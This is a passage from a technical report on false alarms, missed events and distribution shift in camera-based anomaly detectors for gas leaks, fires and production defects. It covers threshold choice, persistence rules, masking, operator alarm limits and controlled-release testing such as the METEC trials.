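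Whether the lower threshold is justified depends on how people respond to each alarm. If someone watches a video for 30 seconds, 10,800 false alarms take 90 hours, and missing a serious fire is clearly worse. If a technician goes out for an hour each time, the false alarms take more than five working years, and few small gas leaks would justify that.

*Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) states that in real production, missing a defective part costs much more than a false positive. That is probably right for a single error, but a plant with rare defects has far more false positives than misses, so each miss has to cost many times more than a false positive before misses cost more in total.

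The formula also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which is too optimistic because it ignores alarm fatigue. IOGP's *Lessons in alarm management for well operations* (2024) describes the 2018 blowout at the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma. Drillers on both shifts had switched off the whole alarm system, probably because it produced so many non-critical alarms, and they missed signs that gas was entering the well.

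With a labelled-event detector, a plant can instead set the threshold so that the system catches a chosen share of known events. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) did this for two detectors with a target of 95%. The detectors caught over 99% of images with both fire and smoke but only about 91% to 92% of those with smoke alone. The easy images made up for the hard ones, which is a problem for early warning because faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire. A plant most concerned with detecting smoke should calibrate on smoke images separately. Very strict targets also work poorly, because some images are missed at every usable threshold, and lowering the threshold to catch the last few mostly adds false alarms.

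### Requiring several positives in a row

A system can also wait for the score to stay high before it raises an alarm. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a paper on warnings about business processes, calls this delayed firing. It recommends choosing the threshold and the delay together, since a longer delay may allow a lower threshold.

If errors at the invented site were independent, the chance of two false positives in a row from one camera would be 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. Requiring two positives in a row before raising an alarm would then cut false alarms from 29 a day to one every five weeks.

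But errors from the same camera are not independent, because whatever caused the first one is usually still there a minute later. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* lists typical causes of false alarms, such as a forest in fog, clouds over mountains and a warm wall lamp, and all of these persist from one frame to the next. Suppose half of all false positives at the invented site are followed by another. The 29 a day then form about 14 runs, and about 7 last at least two minutes. The two-minute rule therefore leaves about 7 false alarms a day, roughly 250 times as many as there would be if errors were independent. If nine in ten are followed by another, there are only about 3 runs a day, but the rule removes hardly any of them.

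Misses cluster too. A leak that scores low because the gas is at the same temperature as the background will probably score low in the next frame as well, so checking ten frames gives a much lower chance of detecting it than ten independent checks would.

Persistence rules can still help a lot where the false positives are brief. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) tested one on 49 fire and smoke videos. The rule cut the share of harmless clips that raised an alarm from 52% (13 of 25) to 4% (1 of 25), and the system still detected 23 of the 24 real events. With so few clips, the actual false-alarm rate could be near 20%, and a rate per clip doesn't convert into a number per day. On still images, by comparison, filters on colour, size and confidence cut false alarms from 19.4% to 8.9%, but detection fell from 89.7% to 53.6%. Video lets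 the system reject false positives without discarding so many real events.

Requiring consecutive positives is fragile because one low score resets the count. The system could instead rathe alarm after, for example, three positives in the last five decisions, and clear it only when there is at most one. *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition for Subtle Robbery Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2026) uses a similar rule, with separate on and off conditions to stop the alarm flickering. Its window of about 0.4 seconds is long enough to remove noise from single frames, but a plant where drifting steam causes false alarms needs a window longer than a typical puff.

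If the system makes one decision a minute, requiring three positives in a row delays the alarm by at least two minutes. That hardly matters for a small leak, but it might for a fire, so a flame camera should make decisions several times a second and apply the rule over a few seconds.

If the false positives come in long runs, merging them is more useful than waiting. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) reports that an audio detector on one volunteer's phone produced 304 false alarms in about 57 hours, and that ignoring repeats with a 30-minute timeout reduced these to 20. For another volunteer, the number fell from 1,197 to 14. False alarms from cameras may cluster differently, but the same principle applies. A real event during the timeout would raise no new alarm, so the system should at least let a much higher score, or a detection in another part of the view, override the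 timeout.

### Masking parts of the view

If false alarms keep coming from the same spot, such as a lamp, a vent or a reflective tank, the plant can set the software to ignore that part of the image. This works well against lasting causes, which a persistence rule does not filter out. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) similarly recommends starting with the few "bad actors" that repeat most often when reducing process alarms.

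Nothing inside a mask can be detected, however, and a mask can easily cover more than the source of the false alarms. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, several false alarms came from hillside cameras that marked a small spot near the horizon, and the researchers could not tell whether some of these were distant smoke that nobody had labelled. Masking the horizon would have stopped these alarms but might also have hidden real fires. On a gas site, a mask over a vent may also hide a leaking flange behind it.

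A temporary mask is often safer. *From managing to optimizing alarms*, by Slaugenhaupt, describes the options in ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management: an operator can "shelve" an alarm for a while, or the system can suppress it automatically under defined conditions. For example, a camera could ignore the flare tip only while the control system shows that the flare is lit. The plant should keep a list of all masks and check them whenever someone moves or replaces a camera.

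### Two thresholds

A plant can use two thresholds to avoid choosing between many false alarms and many misses. A score above the upper threshold raises an immediate alarm, a score below the lower one triggers no action, and a person reviews anything in between.

At the invented site, an upper threshold of 4.26 and a lower threshold of 3.09 give about 9 false immediate alarms a month. Of the real events, 77% raise an immediate alarm, 20% go to review, and the system still misses 3%. If there is one real event a month, about one immediate alarm in 12 is real, compared with one in 890 before, so the operator has a much better reason to act on an alarm.

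The review band receives about 28 images a day, which take seven minutes to check at 15 seconds each. Only roughly one image in 4,200 shows a real event, or about one every five months, and a reviewer who sees real events so rarely may well overlook one. Images also wait before anyone looks at them, so this band suits slow leaks better than fires.

The lower threshold can easily be set too low. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) describes a system whose first stage passes suspicious images to a second stage. A threshold at the 99th percentile of normal scores would have flagged about 2 of the 229 normal images. The developers used a threshold 7.7 times lower, which caught all 20 defects but flagged 49.3% of the normal images. They acknowledge that they chose it using those same 20 defects. Even if they had fixed the threshold in advance, catching all 20 would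 be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 14%. At the invented site, a first stage like this would send about 14,200 images a day to the second stage, too many for people to review, so the second stage would have to be software.

Some evidence suggests that people work better with graded alarms. In *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulation*, participants at a simulated control panel trusted three-state alarms more than two-state ones and performed better with them. Checking camera images is a different task, so a plant should test graded alarms with its own operators.

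### How many alarms an operator can handle

The usual benchmarks come from ISA-18.2 and from EEMUA 191, a British industry guide. The IChemE Safety Centre summarises them for a single operator console:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood (more than 10 in ten minutes) | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

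One alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day. The hypothetical site's 29 false alarms a day would use up a fifth of that. If its threshold were calibrated on only 200 images, it would have 143 false alarms a day, which would use up nearly all of it. A 1% false-positive rate would produce 288 a day, or 12 an hour, which is the most an operator can manage in the long run according to the guidance that Chemical Engineering cites.

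These limits cover all the alarms at a console, and many consoles have no room for more. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation. It also describes experiments suggesting that the limits are conservative. Refinery operators and pipeline controllers kept up with 25 simulated alarms per ten minutes for an hour, spending roughly 19 to 26 seconds on each, and fell behind only at 30. But they had no other work to do, and verifying a possible gas leak can take far longer than 26 seconds.

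The benchmarks apply to large plants with central control rooms, and the IChemE Safety Centre advises smaller sites to adjust them. The Centre's summary relies on the 2013 edition of EEMUA 191, so a plant that wants to quote the limits should check them in the fourth edition, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from the UK safety regulator, requires every alarm to be useful and to have a defined response, so staying under the limit isn't enough. An alarm that is false 889 times out of 890 hardly meets that standard, even at 29 a day. It would make more sense to put such detections in a review list, without a sound or flashing light, and to keep the control-room alarm for scores above the upper threshold.

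Averages can also hide bursts of alarms. When fog reaches the invented site, all 20 cameras may raise an alarm within a few minutes, which is enough to count as a flood by the definition above. Slaugenhaupt recommends suppressing the resulting alarms once operators know their common cause. At this site, the system would send one message that fog has made the cameras unreliable, so that someone can arrange another way to watch for leaks.

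## Finding the conditions under which the detector fails

Fog is one example of a distribution shift, a difference between the images used to build a detector and the ones it now receives. When normal images stop resembling the calibration images, the detector may raise more false alarms, miss more real events, or both. Operators notice the false alarms quickly, but the misses can go unnoticed for months.

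### How a shift causes false alarms

In the small PatchCore example, the memory held the normal vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the threshold was 1. A normal patch at (1, 0) matches a stored vector exactly, so it scores 0. Suppose a replacement lamp adds (1, 1) to every feature vector. The patch moves to (2, 1). The nearest stored vector is still (1, 0), but the distance is now √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41, which is above the threshold, so the detector rejects a good item.

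The defective patch also moves, from (3, 2) to (4, 3), and its score rises from 2.83 to 4.24. It still scores far above the normal patch, so the AUROC might not change. But the plant's threshold is still 1, so good items now fail.

The same thing happens at the invented site if a change in the weather raises every normal score by one standard deviation. The threshold of 3.09 is then only 2.09 standard deviations above the average normal score. The false-positive rate rises from 0.1% to 1.8%, and the site gets about 527 false alarms a day instead of 29. If leak scores stay the same, the AUROC drops only from 99.98% to 99.77%.

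If dirt on one lens at the invented site shifts the scores of that camera alone, it produces about 26 false alarms a day, and the site's total nearly doubles. Slow changes are harder to spot. *From Benchmarks to Reality* (Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) mentions ageing lights as one cause of shift on production lines. If normal scores at the invented site rose by a tenth of a standard deviation each month, there would be 40 false alarms a day after one month, 138 after five and 527 after ten.

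In *ShiftSplit-AD*, Muhamath (2026) tested a detector on photographs of bottles from MVTec AD. Much like PatchCore, the detector compares image patches with stored patches from normal images. At the threshold used, it flagged 5% of clean normal images. When Muhamath added random noise to the normal images, the detector flagged all of them, and its AUROC fell from 100% to 74%. On four other products, the same noise barely changed the average AUROC (98.9% before, 98.8% after), but the false-alarm rate can change even when the AUROC is stable.

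Software can't always tell a shift from a defect by how much of the image has changed. New lighting usually affects the whole view and a scratch affects only a few patches, but the difference can be small. Muhamath divided each bottle image into 256 patches and counted how many accounted for 80% of its total difference from the stored normal patches. The average was 174 for noisy normal bottles, 159 for clean normal bottles and 142 for defective ones. A large defect can also cover most of the view, and a reflection can be as small as a scratch.

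### How a shift causes misses

Fog, blur and low contrast make an anomaly look more like its surroundings. Suppose the defective patch at (3, 2) lies on a plate whose normal patches are at (1, 0), and blur makes its vector a mix of three parts plate and one part defect. Real features don't mix this neatly, but in this example the vector becomes (1.5, 0.5), the score drops to 0.71, and the patch no longer raises an alarm. The rest of the plate looks much the same as before, so there is no rise in false alarms to warn anyone.

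If fog lowered leak scores at the invented site by two standard deviations without changing normal scores, the detector would catch 46% of leaks instead of 97%, and it would still raise 29 false alarms a day.

A changed scene can also make an anomaly resemble something normal. Cao, Zhu and Pang (2023), in *Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shift*, point out that some anomalies in changed images get low anomaly scores because they share features with the backgrounds in the training images.

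People can also cause misses by raising the threshold to reduce false alarms. When the weather raises false alarms at the invented site to 527 a day, a threshold of 4.09 brings them back to 29. If the weather has also raised leak scores by one standard deviation, the detector still catches 97% of leaks. If leak scores haven't changed, it catches only 82%. Staff can count false alarms every day, but they see about one leak a month, so they can't easily tell whether leak scores have risen too.

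Detection may also stay at 82% after the weather improves. Once normal scores return to their usual level, the higher threshold produces fewer than one false alarm a day, so nobody has a reason to lower it again. With one event a month, the site then misses one about every five or six months, compared with one every three years at the old threshold.

### Why scores fall so far between datasets

PatchCore scores much lower on two datasets whose test images differ from the training images in conditions such as lighting, though this shift may not explain the whole drop. Its AUROC is 99.1% on MVTec AD but 71.0% on AeBAD-S, a set of photographs of aero-engine blades in which lighting, viewpoint, alignment and scale differ between the training and test images. Its AU-PRO is 92.7% on MVTec AD but 53.8% on MVTec AD 2, which includes lighting absent from the training images. Han, Chu and colleagues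 (2026), who report these figures in *SPARC*, warn that such comparisons mix the effect of the shift with differences in objects, defects, image geometry and overall difficulty.

(AU-PRO also depends on how many false-positive pixels the calculation allows. The figures above allow up to 30%. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SuperAD*, attach the 53.8% to a stricter limit of 5%, but this is probably a slip, since PatchCore's published scores at that limit are much lower.)

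The detector's performance on AeBAD-S depended heavily on the type of defect. Muhamath tested the bottle detector on this dataset, using 521 normal blade images for training and 1,639 images for testing. The AUROC was 67.8% overall, 89% for breakdown, 63% for grooves, 59% for fractures and 54% for ablation. Muhamath compared each type with the same 490 normal images, so differences in the normal images can't explain the spread. If the blade set had contained only breakdown defects, the same detector would have looked fairly robust.

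MVTec AD 2 is harder than its predecessor even when the lighting stays the same. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) describes eight inspection tasks that include transparent and overlapping objects, normal items that vary a lot, and extremely small defects. The plastic contaminants in the rice images, for example, cover less than 0.1% of the image, according to Zhang and colleagues.

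Liang and Osorio Rivera's results for INP-Former can be used to roughly separate the effect of lighting from that of harder objects and defects. INP-Former's AUROC was 99.7% on MVTec AD but 68.2% on the MVTec AD 2 test images with the same lighting as the training images, a drop of more than 31 points. Changing the lighting lowered it by at most another 4 points in any condition that covered more than one kind of object. At least for this detector, most of the gap between the datasets therefore comes from harder objects and defects.

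Results can also differ between tests on the same dataset. When Han and colleagues ran PatchCore on AeBAD-S, they got an AUROC of 64.1%, about seven points below the published figure. A detector may also do well on one shifted dataset and badly on another. AnomalyCLIP, which uses general text prompts instead of stored normal images, scored 78.9% on AeBAD-S but only 52.5% on MVTec AD 2, where PatchCore scored 68.7%. Anyone who claims that a detector is "robust to shift" therefore needs to specify the shift and the objects.

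### The same objects in different light

A cleaner comparison keeps the objects and defects the same and changes only the conditions. Cao and colleagues did this in 2023 by digitally altering the MVTec AD test images. RD4AD, which was among the best detectors at the time and the basis for their own method, had an AUROC of 98.6% on the original images, 96.5% after a change in brightness, 94.1% after a change in contrast and 90.1% with noise. Blur made no real difference to RD4AD (98.9%), but an older method, f-AnoGAN, fell from 75.7% to 38.0% with the same blur, which is worse than guessing.

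Contrast changes reduced detection performance much more when Cao and colleagues made them more severe. At the two highest levels, AUROC was about 30 to 35 points lower for RD4AD and the other existing methods they compared. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since developed stronger detectors and because a digital change in brightness doesn't move shadows or create reflections the way a real lamp can.

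The MVTec AD 2 dataset contains photographs of each object under real lamps in at least four kinds of lighting, such as regular, underexposed, overexposed and with extra light sources. One of its two hidden test sets has only the regular lighting of the training images. The other shows the same scenes, with the lighting for each image drawn at random from the four to six kinds available for that object. MVTec, the company behind the dataset, keeps the correct answers on its own server, which makes it harder to tune a detector to the test.

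The table gives the pixel-level F1 score, which combines the share of flagged pixels that are defective with the share of defective pixels that the detector flags. The score depends on a threshold, as an alarm does. The first seven rows are baseline results from the MVTec AD 2 paper, as Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues list them. RD is another name for RD4AD. ISVL won a 2025 competition on the dataset, and SuperADD is a 2026 entry that Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues describe in *SuperADD*.

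| Method | Regular lighting | Mixed lighting | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% | 8% |
| RD | 18.1% | 16.7% | 8% |
| RD++ | 19.2% | 16.7% | 13% |
| DSR | 10.9% | 9.5% | 13% |
| EfficientAD | 15.4% | 8.0% | 48% |
| SimpleNet | 17.7% | 8.7% | 51% |
| MSFlow | 21.8% | 9.0% | 59% |
| ISVL | 53.8% | 51.4% | 4% |
| SuperADD | 57.4% | 54.4% | 5% |

MSFlow scored highest of the seven baselines in regular lighting, but its score dropped the most when the lighting varied. A plant that chose a detector by its score in regular lighting would have picked the one most affected by changes in lighting. PatchCore's small drop doesn't make it a good choice, because it found almost nothing in either set. The drops probably understate the effect of unfamiliar lighting, because about a fifth of the images in the mixed set would still have had regular lighting if each kind was equally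 likely.

The average scores of the two newer methods fall only a little, partly because developers now vary the brightness of the training images. But the change varies widely between objects, so a method with a good average can still fail on the product a plant inspects. SuperADD's score for rice was slightly higher in mixed lighting (74.3% compared with 73.8%), while its score for metal cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%. EfficientAD lost about an eighth of its score on fruit jelly but nearly all of it on rice, where it fell from 15.0% to 0.5%.

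Measured by AU-PRO, which covers a range of thresholds, the methods also change order when the lighting changes. Liang and Osorio Rivera list published scores at the 5% limit for images 256 pixels wide. In regular lighting, EfficientAD scored 30.8% and PatchCore 28.8%. In mixed lighting, EfficientAD fell to 19.2% and PatchCore only to 26.0%. EfficientAD lost 38% of its AU-PRO, compared with 48% of its F1 score. Some of the extra loss in F1 may come from a threshold that no longer suits the images. Larger images don't solve the problem, since PatchCore's relative loss grew from 10% at 256 pixels to 15% at 512.

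Liang and Osorio Rivera also broke down INP-Former's results by type of lighting, using the public part of the dataset. Underexposure lowered AUROC by 4.0 points and AU-PRO by 4.7, while overexposure raised both slightly. One of the other lighting changes that covered at least seven kinds of object lowered AU-PRO by 9.3 points but AUROC by only 1.7. Under that lighting, the detector still ranked defective images above normal ones about as well as before, but it outlined the defects less accurately.

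The size of the individual changes is uncertain. Liang and Osorio Rivera trained each model once, and for each object and type of lighting they had 15 defective images and only 4 to 12 normal ones. With four normal images, the AUROC falls by 25 points if just one of them goes from the lowest anomaly score to the highest. They also calculated the AUROC separately for each type of lighting, so it would stay the same if the scores of normal and defective images rose equally.

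Image-level F1 scores can also mislead because a detector that flags every image can score well when most of the images show a defect. With 15 defective images and 4 to 12 normal ones, such a detector would score between 71% and 88%. SuperAD, the earlier method from which Roming and colleagues developed theirs, scored 70.2% in regular lighting and 74.4% in mixed lighting. If the hidden sets have a similar proportion of defective images, the higher score may partly reflect more false alarms.

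### Shifts at real sites

Lighting is only one of the things that change. The table lists common shifts by cause, with the errors they are likely to produce.

| Cause | Examples | Likely false alarms | Likely misses | How it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light and weather | Low sun, shadows, rain, fog, darkness | Glare, moving shadows, wet surfaces | Fog or darkness hides the event | Within minutes or hours, often daily |
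| Camera movement or dirt | Loose mount, lost focus, dust or drops on the lens | Displaced background, smears | Blur, part of the site out of view | Suddenly or over weeks |
| New equipment | Scaffolding, a parked tanker, a different camera | Unfamiliar object or image quality | Object blocks the view | Suddenly, often on a known date |
| Changed product | New supplier, colour or printed design | Every new item looks unusual | New pattern hides a defect | Suddenly, usually on a known date |
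| Season | Snow, leaves, crops, cold air | Unfamiliar background | Plants block the view, gas shows less contrast | Over weeks, or overnight with snow |

A detector's overall probability of detection can hide its failures in bad weather if the bad weather is brief. Suppose that fog covers the invented site for 2% of the time, and that during fog the detector flags half of all normal images and catches only 10% of leaks. The fog produces an average of 288 false alarms a day, about 90% of the total, but lowers the overall probability of detection only from 97% to about 95%. The site should therefore calculate its error rates separately for fog, rain, night and clear daylight.

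Some detection failures recur at particular times of day. A steel tank that is warmer than the air by day and cooler at night matches the air temperature twice a day. Around those times, an infrared camera can miss a plume in front of the tank, even in clear weather. Tests run only at noon won't reveal this problem.

Reflections and poor focus affect ordinary cameras too. Zhang and colleagues show typical failures of SuperAD, including false alarms on bright reflections and air bubbles, and missed objects that were out of focus.

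A small camera movement matters most when the software depends on position. For a camera with a 60° view and images 1,920 pixels wide, a one-degree knock moves the picture by about 32 pixels, or almost 0.9 metres at a distance of 50 metres. That would disrupt a method such as PaDiM, which needs aligned images. With any method, a mask over a steaming vent would leave part of the vent exposed, which could cause false alarms, and might cover the flange beside it, which could cause misses.

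New equipment can trigger hundreds of alarms from a single cause. If a tanker parks in view of one camera at the invented site for eight hours and scores above the threshold throughout, it triggers 480 alarms. The tanker also hides whatever is behind it, so even a correct decision to ignore it leaves part of the site unwatched. Replacing a camera with a newer model can also change the images the detector receives, because the new camera may sharpen or compress them differently. An update to the camera's software can do the same, and the plant may not know about it.

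A product change is usually easier to manage because it is planned, and the plant can photograph normal examples of the new design before production starts. Supervised detectors need these photographs as much as one-class detectors do. The supervised detectors in *Kaputt* (2025), a large study of visual defect detection, reached an AUROC of up to 94.27%, but struggled with items whose printed design looked like damage, such as a picture of a hole, and with materials that crease naturally. A new package design could therefore cause false alarms in a detector that had worked well before.

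Seasonal shifts take the longest to test. Calibration images collected from May to July show no snow or bare trees and cover few hours of darkness. Even if there are as many as Deng's rule requires, the guarantee doesn't extend to January. Until the site has been through a full year, staff should treat each new season as a condition in which the error rates are unknown.

### Outdoor plants and pipeline routes

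This evidence is thin for outdoor plants and pipeline routes. AeBAD-S shows engine blades, and MVTec AD 2 shows products in artificial light. *MIAD* (2022), which presents a dataset for maintenance inspection, classes the original MVTec AD as indoor manufacturing too. None of the lighting experiments above measured how rain, snow or seasonal plant growth affects detection by a camera beside a pipeline. They show that a shift in conditions can severely degrade a detector's performance and that some methods handle it much better than others, but an operator can't use their percentages to predict errors outdoors.

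Performance losses could well be larger in open scenes, since Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues note that conditions in manufacturing are generally more stable. Even in manufacturing, researchers at the car-parts maker Valeo and at Intel report in *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* that new methods often fail in production, partly because the popular datasets come from controlled laboratories and contain artificial defects.

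Cheptonui's trial at an active site in Alberta is closer to what a plant operator needs, but not all the systems it tested used cameras, and one overall error rate for each system doesn't show which conditions caused the errors. The helicopter survey in Utah covered thousands of outdoor facilities, but it counted only visible plumes, so we can't tell from its count how many were missed because of cold air.

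Unlike a fixed camera, a camera flown along a pipeline has a different viewpoint on every flight, which makes detection harder. An object that is 40 pixels wide from a drone at 30 metres is only 30 pixels wide from 40 metres. Wind tilts the camera, and the sun's position changes between flights. Han and colleagues state that changing the viewpoint substantially reduces performance on AeBAD-S, a dataset of blade photographs, though a blade is a much simpler subject than a strip of countryside.

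A long route produces so many images that even a moderate shift in scores can add hundreds of false alarms. A hypothetical patrol that photographs 100 kilometres of pipeline every 20 metres takes 5,000 images per flight. In spring, the threshold flags 1% of normal images, or 50 per flight. If the scores of normal images follow a bell curve and summer crops raise them by one standard deviation, the number flagged rises to about 460. A crew able to check 50 places from the air or by road could not check 460, and would probably raise the threshold.

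An operator can start to fill the gap with recordings from its own site or route. People first confirm that the images show no anomalies and sort them by weather, time of day, season and camera. They then run the detector on each group at the threshold used in service and compare the false-positive rates. As with calibration images, the number of separate occasions matters more than the number of frames, so a few images from each of ten foggy mornings are better evidence than 1,200 from a single hour of fog.

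This method finds only the conditions that cause false alarms, since normal images contain no anomalies for the detector to miss. To find the conditions that cause misses, the operator needs images of real or staged events in the same fog, darkness or snow.

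## Testing the system before relying on it

A staged event is one that testers cause themselves, so they know its time, location and size. For a gas camera, this usually means a controlled-release test, in which testers release gas at known rates and times and compare the system's reports with their record of the releases. On a production line, testers can mix marked defective items in with good ones. Such tests can show which conditions cause misses and how large an event must be for the system to detect it reliably.

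### Deciding what counts as a detection

A test's result depends heavily on what the testers count as success. *Performance Assessment of the Earthview BluBird Continuous Emission Monitoring System* (Maslanik, Yoon and Givhan, 2026) analyses a trial in which up to five leaks ran at once. The system reached 90% detection at 0.64 kilograms of methane an hour when it only had to detect that something was leaking, but needed more than 10 kilograms an hour when it had to report every leak separately. BluBird uses point sensors, not cameras, and all three authors work for its maker, which benefits from the easier definition. The distinction still matters for cameras, because the easier definition is enough only if operators survey the whole site after any alarm. If they repair only what the system reports, they need a separate report for each leak.

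The definition also needs a time limit and a location. An alarm two hours after a fire started is a miss in practice, and so is one that sends a technician to the wrong tank.

The plant then chooses the smallest event it needs to detect. It should base this choice on the harm the event would do, not on the sensitivity stated in the vendor's brochure. A leak is measured by its release rate. A crack might be measured by its length, and a fire by the area of its flames and their distance from the camera. Suppose the hypothetical site chooses a leak of 0.3 kilograms of methane an hour, or about 7 kilograms a day.

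### Staging the events

Much of the public evidence on methane monitors comes from the Methane Emissions Technology Evaluation Center (METEC), an outdoor test site at Colorado State University. *Controlled Testing of Next Generation Leak Detection and Quantification Solutions* (Ilonze, 2025) describes METEC's procedure for testing continuous monitoring systems. The site has disused wellheads, separators and tanks with 198 hidden release points. Vendors install their systems as they would for a customer, take part in a mock test and then leave. METEC then releases gas day and night for at least 11 weeks, without telling the vendors when, where, how much or for how long. It stops the gas between experiments so that the systems can detect when each one begins and ends.

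This secrecy, called blinding, is needed because a vendor who knows a release is due can lower the threshold for an hour or watch the video more carefully. For the same reason, the plant should fix the threshold, the masks, the persistence rule and the software version before the test begins, and keep them the same in service.

Testers should also find out how much help the system gets from people. In METEC's trials, some vendors took days or weeks longer to report because staff had to interpret the data and prepare the reports. A plant that expects an automatic alarm within minutes should test the system without that help.

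The number of events to stage depends on the detection rate the test is meant to demonstrate. A system with a true detection probability of 90% would have a 0.9²⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of catching 29 staged releases in a row. Catching 29 out of 29 therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the system detects more than 90% of releases of that size under those conditions. If it misses one, the test needs 46 releases in total to support the same claim.

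Testers need a separate set of releases for each important condition. To support the claim separately for calm days, windy days, calm nights and windy nights, the invented site would need 116 releases without a miss. At 15 minutes each, with 15 minutes between them, that takes 58 hours of suitable weather. Testers should spread the releases over many days, as with calibration images.

### Including enough quiet periods

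A test also needs many periods with no event, since only these can show how often the system raises an alarm for nothing. If it raises no false alarm in *n* independent quiet periods, the true rate could still be as high, at 95% confidence, as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. So 300 quiet periods without a false alarm rule out a rate above about 1% per period. In terms of time, showing that a site has fewer than one false alarm a month takes about three months without any. Having 20 cameras doesn't shorten this if the limit applies to the whole site.

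Quiet periods in the test should be free of faults but still include normal activity, such as tankers arriving, vents steaming and welding, because these cause the false alarms in service.

*Single-Blind Controlled Release Testing* (Fasasi, 2025) reports a 57-day test in south Texas of a network of six sensor units whose technology is confidential. The test covered 5,153 reporting intervals of 15 minutes, and the system had a false-positive rate of 0.2%. At 96 intervals a day, that would be about six false reports a month, which a much shorter test could easily have missed. However, Fasasi counted an interval as negative whenever the release rate was below 2.5 kilograms an hour, so some negative intervals contained gas. The false-positive rate may therefore not apply to a site with no leaks.

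### Fitting a detection curve

A single detection rate says little if the events differ in size. Testers therefore fit a curve that gives the probability of detection for each size. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bx*))

Here *x* is the size of the event, and the fitting software finds the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed detections and misses most likely. If *b* is positive, the curve rises in an S shape towards 1. It reaches 90% at *x* = (2.2 − *a*)/*b*, because the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is about 2.2.

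Suppose a test at the invented site gives *a* = −2 and *b* = 14, with *x* in kilograms an hour. The probability of detection is then 35% at 0.1, 90% at 0.3 and 99% at 0.5. With 100 releases at 0.1 and 100 at 0.5, the system would detect about 67% of them. With 20 at 0.1 and 180 at 0.5, it would detect 93%. Testers can therefore raise the overall share detected by using more large releases, without changing the detector.

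The curve has to include some missed releases, because if every release is large enough to detect, the data can't show where detection starts to fail. METEC's staff therefore looked at interim results and chose later release rates to fill the gaps in the curve.

With the values above, the logistic curve also wrongly gives a 12% probability of detecting a leak of size zero. Ilonze therefore rejected it for METEC's detection curves and mostly fitted a power curve that passes through zero. Replacing *x* with its logarithm also solves the problem, because the probability then falls to zero as the leak shrinks. The choice of curve matters most for small leaks, which are the majority at many sites.

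The fitted 90% size can be very uncertain. For one of the systems at METEC, the best estimate was 9.9 kilograms an hour, with a 95% range from 5.1 to 56.9. Plant operators who see only the best estimate might think they have a usable limit.

### RedLook's results at METEC

SENSIA's RedLook, the fixed camera system introduced earlier, went through two controlled-release trials in 2024. One was at METEC and the other at TADI, a test site that the oil company TotalEnergies runs in Pau, France. EPA gives these results in its description of the method:

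| | METEC, June | TADI, June and September |
|---|---|---|
| Releases analysed | 202 | 68 |
| Detected | 189 | 67 |
| Missed | 13 | 1 |
| False alarms | 1 | 0 |
| Gas-free test periods | Not stated | 3 |
| Release rates (kg/h) | 0.0007 to 6.7 | 0.01 to 308 |
| Length of each release | 14 to 18 minutes | About 45 minutes |
| Vendor knew start and stop times | No | Yes |

At METEC, RedLook detected 93.6% of the releases. For a share *s* of *n* releases, a standard 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

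(*s* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. Putting in *s* = 0.936 and *n* = 202 gives 0.928 ± 0.034, or about 89% to 96%. This covers only the luck of the draw among similar releases. It doesn't tell a plant what share of its own leaks the system would catch, since the 202 releases ranged from less than a gram an hour to almost 7 kilograms. The mean leak in the California data was 0.019 kilograms an hour, near the bottom of that range.

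The leak size that the system is estimated to detect 90% of the time, 0.27 kilograms an hour, is more useful because it refers to a particular leak size. The estimate comes from a logistic curve fitted to data that included only 13 misses. EPA plots alternative curves to show the uncertainty but doesn't state a range for the 0.27. EPA approved the system for an alerting threshold of 1 kilogram an hour, which leaves at least some margin.

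Wind probably changes the 90% size a good deal. A second curve, which divides each release rate by the wind speed, reaches 90% at 0.05 kilograms an hour for each metre per second of wind. Taken at face value, this means 0.1 kilograms an hour in a wind of 2 metres per second and 0.5 in a wind of 10. The two curves agree at about 5.4 metres per second. The wind during the trial averaged about 4 metres per second, so the 90% size should be larger at a windier site.

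Besides the 202 releases, EPA lists another 36 as excluded from the analysis but gives no reason for each. Test centres often have good reasons to exclude a release, such as a fault in the release itself or a system that was offline. But the 36 make up 15% of all 238 releases. If RedLook had missed all of them, its detection rate would have been 79%, and if it had detected all of them, 95%. A buyer should ask for the list of excluded releases and the reason for each, because excluding releases made in unsuitable weather is fair only if the plant has another way to find leaks in that weather.

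The trial also covered little variety. All the gas came from two groups of equipment, wellheads and tanks, with three release points in each. An average of about 34 releases per point is plenty for testing those six places, but the trial included no releases at a compressor building or a pipe rack. Cameras detect a gas plume by its contrast with the background, so the system is effectively untested against backgrounds the trial didn't include.

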